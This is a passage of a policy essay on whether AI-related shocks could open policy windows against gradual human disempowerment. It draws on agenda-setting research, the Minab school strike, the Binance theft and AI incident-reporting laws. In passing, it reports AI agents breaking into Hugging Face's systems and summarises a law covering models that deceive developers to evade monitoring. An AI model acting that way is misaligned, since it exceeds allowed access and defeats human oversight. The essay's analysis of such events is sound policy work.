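Policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience rather than a single event, as the *Exxon Valdez* case suggested. DeLeo and colleagues cite O'Donovan's 2017 research on flooding for this point, and that research also found that the experience of neighbouring places can count. Accumulation plausibly matters because officials can dismiss one flood as a freak event but find that harder after the third. The finding about neighbours is encouraging for international action, since a country might learn from another country's crash.

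The political writer Anton Leicht is less hopeful about later shocks. *Against Wake-Up Calls* argues that the first big AI event will have the largest political effect because it will make politicians decide what they think. By the time a more instructive event comes along, parties will have taken sides and drafted laws. Leicht compares this to France in the 1930s, which responded to German rearmament by working harder on the Maginot Line. The fortifications suited the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went round them.

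Both could be right. Later shocks may add pressure for whatever remedy politicians chose after the first one, which helps only if they chose well. The tanker spills that followed the *Exxon Valdez* were all the same kind of accident, so each was another reason to pass the same bill. AI shocks are likely to be much more varied. If a deepfake scandal is followed by a market crash and then a long blackout, people will build on their experience of the earlier shocks only if they see all three as one problem.

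### How disease outbreaks reached Congress and the newspapers

DeLeo and colleagues measured US political and media attention to disease outbreaks in each quarter from the start of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They counted entries about new diseases in the *Congressional Record*, which records what members say on the floor of Congress, as a measure of political attention. For media attention, they counted *New York Times* stories that named COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine flu or Ebola in the headline or opening paragraphs. They found an average of about 40 entries and 183 stories a quarter.

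They then estimated how both counts changed with the number of human cases worldwide. Because the outbreaks differed much in size, they expressed cases in standard deviations, a measure of how much a disease's quarterly numbers usually varied.

| Outbreak | Cases in one standard deviation | Rise in *Congressional Record* entries | Rise in *New York Times* stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | about 1,729,000 | almost 70% | more than 300% |
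| SARS | about 685 | 16% | 32% |
| Ebola, 2014 | about 1,526 | no clear effect | 39% |
| Avian influenza | about 8 | 32% | no clear effect |

Swine flu and the smaller Ebola outbreaks had no clear effect on either count. SARS only just passed the loosest statistical test for Congress.

The COVID-19 percentages deserve some caution. The paper acknowledges that they rest on nine months of data, and it also appears to read its coefficients directly as percentages, although models of this type normally work in logarithms. On the usual conversion, the coefficient of 0.706 for Congress means entries roughly doubled (e^0.706 is about 2.03). The newspaper coefficient of 3.394 would mean a thirtyfold rise for each standard deviation. That can't hold in general, because cases in mid-2020 were several standard deviations above the average, and the *Times* would have had to print millions of stories.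 It is safer to conclude only that COVID-19 had a far larger effect than earlier outbreaks.

The avian influenza result is perhaps more interesting for AI. An increase of about eight human cases was associated with a 32% rise in mentions in Congress. So few people had caught the virus that politicians must have been responding to what it might do next. A few AI incidents could have a similar effect if people could picture the disaster that might follow.

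COVID-19 does not meet three parts of Birkland's definition. It was not sudden for American policymakers, who had weeks of notice from China. It was global, so the harm was not concentrated in one area. Officials also knew about it before the public did. The CDC, the American public health agency, activated its emergency management structure on 7 January 2020, but widespread news coverage began only in February and March.

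Congress nevertheless acted quickly. It enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. An $8.3 billion public health measure became law two days after its introduction, whereas the Oil Pollution Act had taken nearly seventeen months. But the eleven laws dealt with the effects of the pandemic, through testing, loans, sick leave and unemployment benefits, and none was meant to prevent another pandemic. Members also had to work with remote hearings and few of the informal meetings in which they normally learn from one another.

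A wave of AI job losses could easily produce the same kind of response, because Congress knows how to send people money in an emergency and laid-off workers would need it. The money would not restore the influence those workers had when employers needed their labor.

### Speed and duration

DeLeo and colleagues used these cases to build a typology with two dimensions. The first is how quickly the indicators of a problem accumulate, either gradually or within weeks to a few months. The second is how long the event lasts, with short events lasting a couple of months at most.

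| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual accumulation** | The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s, which rarely worried American policymakers | Avian influenza, which gave governments time to prepare |
| **Rapid accumulation** | SARS and most natural disasters, which get intense attention and then fade | COVID-19, which dominated the agenda and opened several policy windows |

Gradual disempowerment belongs with avian influenza among problems that build slowly and last a long time. That slowness can be an advantage, because it gives policymakers time to act. American policymakers used the years of warning about bird flu to reconsider how their agencies would manage a health emergency and to revise vaccine liability law. But they had a count of human cases and knew what a flu pandemic was. They were also preparing for a disaster rather than trying to stop its cause. A government that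 treated disempowerment the same way might stockpile emergency equipment while continuing to automate.

A problem can move from one cell of the table to another. Suppose graduate unemployment in a dozen countries rises by half within two quarters and stays there for three years. The slow decline in hiring would then resemble COVID-19, changing quickly, lasting a long time and giving politicians repeated opportunities to legislate. Recent market crashes and outages have mostly resembled SARS, which was intense but short. DeLeo and colleagues stress that neither speed nor duration is enough, because politicians still have to choose to act.

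### Three shocks and Birkland's definition

The table shows how well the 2010 flash crash, the CrowdStrike outage and the British Horizon scandal match the five parts of Birkland's definition. Each part earns one point for a clear match and half a point for a partial one. For Horizon, the event being scored is the public's discovery of the scandal through the television drama of January 2024.

| | Flash crash | CrowdStrike outage | Horizon scandal |
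|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 1 | 1 | ½: the discovery was sudden, but the harm had lasted about 24 years |
| Relatively rare | 1 | ½: three large cloud outages followed within 18 months | 1 |
| Harmful, or a sign of possible harm | 1: mostly possible harm, since exchanges cancelled the worst trades | 1 | 1 |
| Concentrated on one area or group | ½: investors in American shares | 0: airlines, hospitals, banks and others in many countries | 1: the subpostmasters |
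| Known to officials and the public together | 1 | 1 | 0: a court had ruled in 2019 |
| Total | 4½ | 3½ | 3½ |

Some of these scores are debatable. One could call CrowdStrike's customers a community of interest, for example, and give the outage another half point.

The totals predict the political response poorly. The outage and the Horizon scandal have the same total, but the scandal led to an Act of Parliament within five months, while Britain left its powers over critical technology suppliers unused for more than a year and a half after the outage. Horizon's victims were a group viewers could get to know, unlike the millions of strangers the outage inconvenienced. Concentrated harm may therefore deserve more weight than the other parts of the definition, though three cases are too few to establish that.

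A gradual loss of human influence spreads its harm widely. A shock that revealed this loss would therefore be more likely to hold attention if it fell on one recognisable group, such as the patients of a hospital whose staff could no longer treat them without an AI system.

### How attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem typically rises and falls. Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, lists the five stages:

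1. The problem exists, but the public has not noticed it.
2. People discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. They realise what significant progress would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem leaves the centre of attention, usually without having gone away.

Hogwood's test of the cycle found that organisational activity on an issue peaked at the same time as public concern or just afterwards. The opportunity to build something therefore seems to come early, before most investigations have finished.

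Opponents of new rules can take advantage of this. Birkland points out that people who want change after an event try to move quickly, while those who oppose it try to slow the process until the public has reached the third stage and is thinking about costs. An AI company that feared a treaty could use a reasonable-sounding request, such as one for a thorough study of the economic effects, to delay the decision instead of having to win the argument in the first month.

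ARRC's *The Issue-Attention Cycle* lists three traits that Downs thought made a problem likely to go through the cycle: most people do not suffer from it directly, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not very exciting. Gradual disempowerment has the second and third traits, and it might appear to have the first, since people could lose influence for years without feeling worse off.

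ARRC also describes a comparison of climate coverage that found the cycle was more pronounced in American media than in French media. If that holds more generally, interest in an AI shock could end in Washington while it is still strong in Paris, and a negotiation needs both governments to be interested at the same time.

Research on climate change suggests that repeated disasters do little to build lasting concern about a slow problem. *Extreme weather events and public attention to climate change in Australia* (Crellin and MacNeil, 2023) found that attention to climate change usually rose after extreme weather between 2008 and 2020, but not for long. The rises did not grow significantly over the period, even though the media had become more likely to connect the weather with the climate. In the United States, Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in 2024, but it did not change people's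 views on climate change or their willingness to vote for politicians who wanted stricter policies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026).

These findings count against a simple reading of O'Donovan's work, because Australians accumulated plenty of experience of fires and floods in those years without giving more lasting attention to the cause. Perhaps accumulated experience helps most with a problem that a community can fix itself, such as weak flood defences, and less with one that depends on what other countries do, as AI would.

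Attention to disasters may also be shrinking. The 2026 paper *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches over a year for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Searches were significantly lower for the hurricanes during and after the pandemic. The paper's explanation is that a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation has numbed people to stories about disasters. That is plausible, but six hurricanes per period is a small sample, and the storms differed in strength and location. Some people may also have switched from Google to social media or chatbots for news.

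### When the unusual becomes normal

People can also stop noticing a change because they have lived with it for a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, looked for this in 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with how far the temperature differed from its 1981–1990 average for that time of year.

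People posted more when the weather was unusual, but the effect faded where the same unusual weather had recurred. Cold weeks that would once have drawn comment no longer did after recurring for more than five years in a row. The researchers estimate that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with the more recent of those years counting most.

People had stopped remarking on the weather without adapting to it. The researchers found that, after five to ten years of exposure, extreme temperatures still worsened the mood of posts that did not mention the weather.

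The same habit would hide a steady loss of human influence. Suppose officials leave 10% of a country's benefit decisions entirely to AI, and the share rises by three percentage points a year. After twenty years it is 70%, which would astonish anyone who remembered the start. But someone who compares it with the average of two to eight years earlier sees a rise of only 15 points. They would have seen the same rise ten years before, so the loss never seems to speed up. Claimants might dislike dealing with the system as much as ever and still regard it as normal.

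Nobody has shown that people adjust to automation at the same speed as to the weather, and Twitter users are not a representative sample. Some changes may take longer to feel normal because people remember the person who used to do the job.

Presenting the same facts differently might help. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) tested two charts of a fictional town's climate history. Some participants saw winter temperatures, and others saw whether the lake had frozen each year. The underlying trends were equally strong. In experiments with 799 participants, those who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who saw the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61% of the time.

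*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of their work, traces the idea to residents of Princeton, New Jersey, who missed skating on a lake that had stopped freezing. In a follow-up with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it had happened. Both charts showed a gradual trend, so the shift was an illusion. The researchers leave open whether noticing the change would make anyone act on it.

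Gradual disempowerment could have yes-or-no measures too. A regulator might use a yearly drill to test whether a bank's staff could run its payments for a day without AI, and publish the result. The first failure would be tied to a particular bank and date, unlike a slow decline in staff numbers. This measure would also be less misleading than the lake chart, because the ability to keep a service running really can disappear at a particular point. Banks would no doubt resist publication, and they could argue with some justification that one failed drill might frighten their customers.

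### Near misses

Near misses can qualify under Birkland's definition, but Leicht thinks they have very little political effect. For example, a test might catch a dangerous model before release, or a supplier might grow suspicious just before sending an AI agent the ingredients for a pathogen. Leicht argues that these stories would suit a presentation to experts, but few would make national headlines.

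The argument matters most if AI disasters become more likely over time but the first ones aren't small. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% in the first year and doubles every year. The chance of getting through four years without one is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92, or about 86%. After four such years, the public would have had only near misses as warnings, but the risk for the fifth year would be 16%. Leicht adds that good safeguards could stop amateurs and leave only determined groups capable of serious harm, so the first successful attack might be a large one.

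Leicht's argument about near misses seems right for dangers that someone stopped in time, which make up most of his examples, but it probably goes too far as a general claim. Events that do little damage can still draw attention when something has visibly gone wrong. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but the reactor partly melted, and the accident dominated American news and led to stricter safety rules. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did limited damage when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, but members of Congress proposed a law within a week. The PHP flaws are an intermediate case, since they alarmed technicians around the world but led mainly to software updates.

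Leicht also expects slow job losses to get little coverage, since no single month's losses would be newsworthy. Political pressure would build only once enough people had lost their jobs, which is later than ideal for a policy meant to prevent those losses.

### Attention without a disaster

The American midterm elections in November 2026 suggest that AI can get political attention without a disaster. AI became a prominent issue as candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. No single catastrophe had put these subjects on the agenda. Voters were reacting to conditions that had built up over months or years, and the election gave them a scheduled chance to respond, so in Kingdon's terms the opening came from the politics stream.

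Then on 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for AI legislation and described the voluntary steps taken by Anthropic, the company he runs. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In it, Amodei gives better security and alignment as the reasons and denies that any incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) shows that the announcement reached the general news that day, although there were no victims or pictures to show.

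The same day, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses both companies' plans. Amodei's principles include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement.

This is evidence that people can act on a trend. The laboratories were responding to how capable their models had become and how much more harm a mistake could do, much as Congress had responded to a few cases of bird flu. But the laboratories see test results that ministers and voters do not. They also acted on risks such as theft, misuse and loss of control over a model, which are much easier to picture than a slow loss of public influence.

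There had also been incidents in the months before the announcements. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the Axios report about frightened employees had appeared six days before the announcements. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the new essay was a sequel to one from September in which Amodei had already called for a slowdown. Amodei's denial covers the immediate reason for the delay, but several smaller events may still have made a delay easier to propose, which would fit O'Donovan's findings.

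One could test this by counting monthly mentions of AI in Congress, as DeLeo and colleagues did for diseases. If indicators were responsible, mentions should have been rising before July and stayed high in quiet months. If incidents were responsible, mentions should have jumped after each one and then fallen back.

Public concern may also push politicians to address only part of the problem. Signé describes research by Schiff (2024), which found that public attention to AI on social media tended to precede attention in Congress when people were discussing the economy, but not when they were discussing ethics. The election arguments about jobs and electricity bills fit that pattern. Politicians would probably notice gradual disempowerment first through its effects on wages and hiring. They could respond with tax cuts or compensation without ever addressing who makes the decisions.

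Even so, because the public is already worried about AI, a moderate failure might now get the sustained coverage that would have required a disaster a few years ago. International action is harder to infer from the events of November, since American voters could choose their representatives and Anthropic could delay its model without another government's consent.

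## Whether AI is recognised as the cause

Even a shock that stays in the news for months will do little for AI policy if people blame it on something else. A shock can lead toward an agreement that protects human influence only if people believe that AI was involved and that the event is a symptom of a wider transfer of control from people to machines.

People can recognise that AI was involved in a shock without recognising that humans have lost control, or the reverse. In the example of the 48-hour blackout, a newspaper might report that the scheduling software failed, and most readers would conclude that the power company needs better software. They would know that AI was involved and want more of it. A retired engineer might then write in to point out that staff used to restore the power in 20 minutes, which identifies the loss of control without mentioning AI.

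### Leicht's argument about missed shocks

Leicht doubts that governments will notice AI's involvement in time. The argument has four steps:

1. Early AI harms will look like familiar trouble. A gang that uses AI to write its phishing emails looks from outside like an unusually skilled gang, and an engineered virus looks like any other virus.
2. AI's part will emerge only after a long investigation, when politicians have moved on.
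3. Governments will meanwhile deal with what they can see. After a cyberattack they might tighten security at power companies, but leave alone the question of what AI models should be willing to help with.
4. The first shock that people do blame on AI, which will do the most to fix politicians' positions, may be a minor one.

Leicht expects a minor shock partly because developers try hardest to prevent the gravest harms, so the ones they miss may be fairly mundane. News coverage also depends on luck. For example, a convincing fake video of a senior policymaker could set off a market panic and lead to rules about video. A wave of layoffs would bring unions and employers into the debate and push aside the people who now work on frontier AI policy. That may worry those people, but it isn't obviously bad for anyone concerned about gradual disempowerment, since unions exist to protect workers'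 bargaining power.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element of the hack was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker. He argued that the other steps needed no AI.

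The theft supports the first step of Leicht's argument, because the public heard about it as a North Korean robbery. But it counts against the second step, because the public learned about the hijacked tool within weeks, while the theft was still news.

A narrow fix would limit what the internal tool can reach, require a second person to approve large transfers, and warn staff about fake recruiters. Someone who saw a structural problem would ask why the company had given software so much access that criminals thought it worth hijacking, and whether the employees who might otherwise have done the work would have been harder to subvert. Segal's remark points toward that question. But the FBI also blamed TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and a hijacked AI tool played no known part in that theft. Thieves this capable might well have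 found another way into Binance. On present evidence, the Binance theft was mostly an ordinary crime, though an exceptionally large one, and the narrow fix is mostly the right one.

Other incidents of 2026, such as the Hugging Face break-in and the Grok images, were clearly about AI from the start. Leicht's first step seems to hold mainly when a criminal uses AI as a tool or when the AI is hidden inside an organisation. Unfortunately, most symptoms of gradual disempowerment would be hidden in this way, so outsiders would see a bank failure, a benefits scandal or an airstrike, but not AI's role in it.

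### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put it at 182 people. In the first 24 hours of the war, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence, suggests targets and helps officers plan strikes. The system reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time.

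People suspected AI almost immediately, before there was much evidence, whereas on Leicht's account suspicion should have come late. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that AI became the prime suspect within days of the strike, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled in public about military uses of Claude. By 11 March, officials had examined whether AI was to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon the next day whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target.

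Later reports shifted the blame away from AI. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that anonymous officials called AI an "unlikely" cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists over many years, and said an internet search could have prevented the disaster.

Later reports made the cause look more complicated:

- An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.
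- Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", according to the sources of Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
- In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) listed three factors that an unreleased Pentagon review had reportedly found: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline turns one of the three into the whole explanation.
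- In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

The companies involved have not accepted blame. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. A source close to the company told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up lists of targets (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*).

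People suspected AI within days, but a reasonably detailed account took nearly seven months. The Pentagon had still published no findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Cohen reports that an officer from outside the responsible command submitted an initial report in April and that the command had held it ever since, so the difficulty of the investigation doesn't explain the delay. Officials say that they needed to look further into failures going back years. One of Cohen's sources called the delay "damage control" and pointed to an episode a year earlier, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claims and the agency's director later lost his job.

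This is worse than the delay Leicht describes, which comes from slow science and detective work. Here the government that had the answer also had the most to lose from publishing it. Meanwhile, attention had weakened. Frankel (2026), in *Pentagon stays quiet about attack on Iranian school*, observed that in almost any other conflict such facts would have been burned into the national memory.

### Why the data always looks guilty

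People can look at the same strike and disagree about whether AI caused it. Suppose, for example, that 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date. One army draws up its target lists by hand and has time to check them. Another uses AI to produce ten times as many targets and gives its reviewers very little time for each.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed per day | 100 | 1,000 |
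| Out-of-date entries among them | 1 | 10 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 90% | 20% |
| Mistaken strikes per day | 0.1 | 8 |

The two armies' databases are equally bad, but the second army makes 80 times as many mistaken strikes. Investigators who examine any one of those strikes will find an old database entry, and they can truthfully report that the AI added no error of its own. They would have to compare the two armies to see the effect of the faster process.

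The real figures suggest how little time people could spend reviewing each decision, though they don't show how long anyone spent on Minab. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cites Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Project Maven, as saying that a 20-person targeting team using AI had outperformed the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

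Different explanations of the strike lead to different remedies, and only some of them would give people more control.

| What people blame | Likely remedy | Effect on human control |
|---|---|---|
| An out-of-date database | Newer data and connected systems | Little |
| A faulty AI system | Better AI, or another supplier | Little |
| Leaders who removed safeguards | Restored staff and procedures | Some |
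| A pace of strikes that people can't check | Limits on how many targets each reviewer handles | More |

The narrow diagnosis blames the database. The structural diagnosis is closest to the last row, and O'Connor supports it with a quote from Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official. He says operators have so little time to review each target that meaningful human control is becoming harder to ensure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* about a related loss of skills. Targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the roles. The military's focus on counterterrorism caused that decline, so the field had already lost many of its experts before AI was introduced.

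The third row gives the view of law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Crootof thinks blaming the technology would be a mistake, even if it turns out to have played a part. Yet restoring the safeguards would probably strengthen human control more than any response based on calling the AI faulty. People may not need to see AI as the cause, so long as they notice that nobody had the time or authority to stop the strike.

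### When nobody keeps a record

Sometimes even a willing investigator might be unable to establish what AI did. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The chief technology officer of US Central Command said that month that machine learning had helped to identify targets in that night's raids. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about al-Rawi, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had meant. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, and none examined the technology used to choose the target.

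Statistics are a poor substitute for such records. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars counted 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

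Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. AI may have made more strikes possible, but shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that isolating AI's effect is almost impossible without knowing which strikes used it. The figures are evidence against the claim that AI targeting reduced harm, but they aren't enough to establish that AI increased it.

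### Treating the symptom

The third step of Leicht's argument, that governments repair the affected sector and leave AI policy alone, describes the response to Minab well. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), published the same day, 22 September, reported how widely the software had spread.

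Reliance on AI may have contributed to the disaster, and officials responded by relying on it for more of the checking. That could save lives, because software can run a web search for every building on a list of 1,000, which 20 people could not do in an hour. If such a check caught 95% of the out-of-date entries in the invented example, mistaken strikes would fall from eight a day to one every two days. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

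But a repair can work and still leave people less able to do the job themselves. Boin and colleagues warn that when officials deal effectively with an early symptom of a creeping crisis, attention may drift and the threat can build up again unnoticed. They add that a society may recognise the crisis but choose to live with it, treating only the occasional outbreak, because people depend on the conditions that cause it. Armies that expect their enemies to use AI and banks that compete with other banks are in much the same position.

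Leicht concedes that improving defences sector by sector may be good AI policy, but thinks it is too slow. This approach is more promising for gradual disempowerment than for dangerous AI models, because people lose influence one sector at a time and might regain some of it the same way. A rule that power companies must employ people who can schedule by hand would be called energy policy, but it would preserve human control. However, each country could adopt such a rule alone, which weakens the case for international action.

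Governments also don't always limit their response to the affected sector. The bills that followed the Hugging Face break-in covered powerful AI models in general, probably because it was hard to blame anything except AI.

### Contests over what a crisis means

After a crisis, people with something at stake compete to define it. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) studied 15 such contests and distinguished three ways of framing an event: as an unfortunate incident that calls for no major change, as a threat to existing arrangements worth defending, or as an opportunity to expose what is wrong with those arrangements. People also argue about whether the causes were within the government's control, which largely decides who takes the blame.

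Trump treated Minab as an incident, telling Fox News in July that old intelligence or a mistake at a busy moment might have been responsible and that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had used the preliminary findings in March to call for reform and accountability within the US military. In Hudson's account, no one may end up being held responsible, because Palantir can point out that it only supplies a platform, the Pentagon that software only supports decisions, and the operator that the data arrived already ranked.

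In November, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that the weaponisation of AI had served aggression against Iran. This may have made the AI explanation harder for Washington to accept, since doing so would look like conceding to a wartime enemy. A shock inside one country's hospitals or banks might avoid this problem, but one that involves two hostile governments probably won't. An AI agreement would need governments that distrust each other to accept roughly the same account of what went wrong.

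Minab also partly tests Leicht's claim that the first shock fixes political positions. The recorded demands for answers in Congress came from Democrats, which suggests that attitudes to the war mattered more than attitudes to AI. Yet the July proposal for security audits was bipartisan, so neither Grok nor Minab seems to have fixed the parties' positions on AI. Leicht could reply that neither was big enough to count as the first real shock, in which case the claim remains untested.

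### What incident reports would catch

Leicht recommends getting much better at tracing harms to AI quickly, while people still care. OpenAI's quick admission after the Hugging Face break-in, for example, gave legislators a clear cause to respond to. Rules that require companies to report incidents could make such quick admissions more common.

The broadest definitions come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and are not binding. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. Its incident monitor lists the school bombing under *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (OECD, 2026), but the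 entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it can't be used to check whether the press was right.

The European Union's AI Act does impose duties. Suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major infrastructure failures. A serious incident is one that causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
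- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The amendments that banned nudification tools also postponed the main high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so this duty has little practical effect yet. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

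California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
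- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

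Neither law would have helped much with the two cases from 2026. The EU law does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, and the California law excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Binance theft was well above California's billion-dollar threshold, but it would probably count only if a frontier model had contributed in one of the ways the law lists. One of these is committing the theft without meaningful human oversight, but the hackers seem to have been in charge throughout.

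The imaginary ministry whose officials approve 998 of every 1,000 AI recommendations without reading them is a harder case, because nobody has died and nothing has broken. California's law would not apply. The OECD's wording might, since it includes harm to communities and harm that builds up over a series of events, but someone would first have to establish that losing a human decision-maker is itself a harm.

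EU law comes closest to requiring that such failures be reported. The AI Act classes systems that help decide who receives public benefits as high-risk, and data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, staff who approve a system's recommendations without reading them might breach claimants' rights, and a breach could become reportable once the high-risk rules apply. Even then, the supplier would have to make the report, and few suppliers would look for evidence that a customer was trusting their product too much.

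Reporting also won't shorten the delay unless somebody publishes the results. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its emergency services office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. The public is unlikely to learn the cause of a particular shock from an anonymised summary that appears months later.

Keeping better records would take fairly little effort. Whitworth's agency already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products, so the military could presumably label strikes too. Investigators of any serious failure, whether in a bank or an army, could routinely record how long the human reviewer had, how often reviewers rejected the system's recommendations, and whether the organisation could have done the work without it. They could do this without deciding whether AI was to blame.

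## What past crises produced internationally

Most research on focusing events covers a single country, usually the United States. When Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, shipowners who disliked it still had to obey it, but a government that dislikes a treaty can refuse to join. A majority of countries therefore gains little by outvoting the ones whose behaviour it most wants to change.

Kingdon's three streams therefore have to come together in several countries at about the same time. Suppose a shock leaves each of five governments with a 70% chance of being willing to negotiate. If they react independently, the chance that all five are willing is only about 17% (0.7⁵). If they all react the same way because they experienced the same shock, the chance is 70%. A moderate shock that hits every major power could therefore be more useful than a severe one that hits a single country.

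### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union did not officially notify the IAEA for two days, by which time radiation had spread over much of Europe. The IAEA's members then moved very quickly, as IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records:

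- On 21 May, the agency's board decided to convene experts to draft two treaties.
- From 21 July to 15 August, experts from 62 countries met in Vienna and agreed both texts by consensus.
- On 26 September, a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted them.

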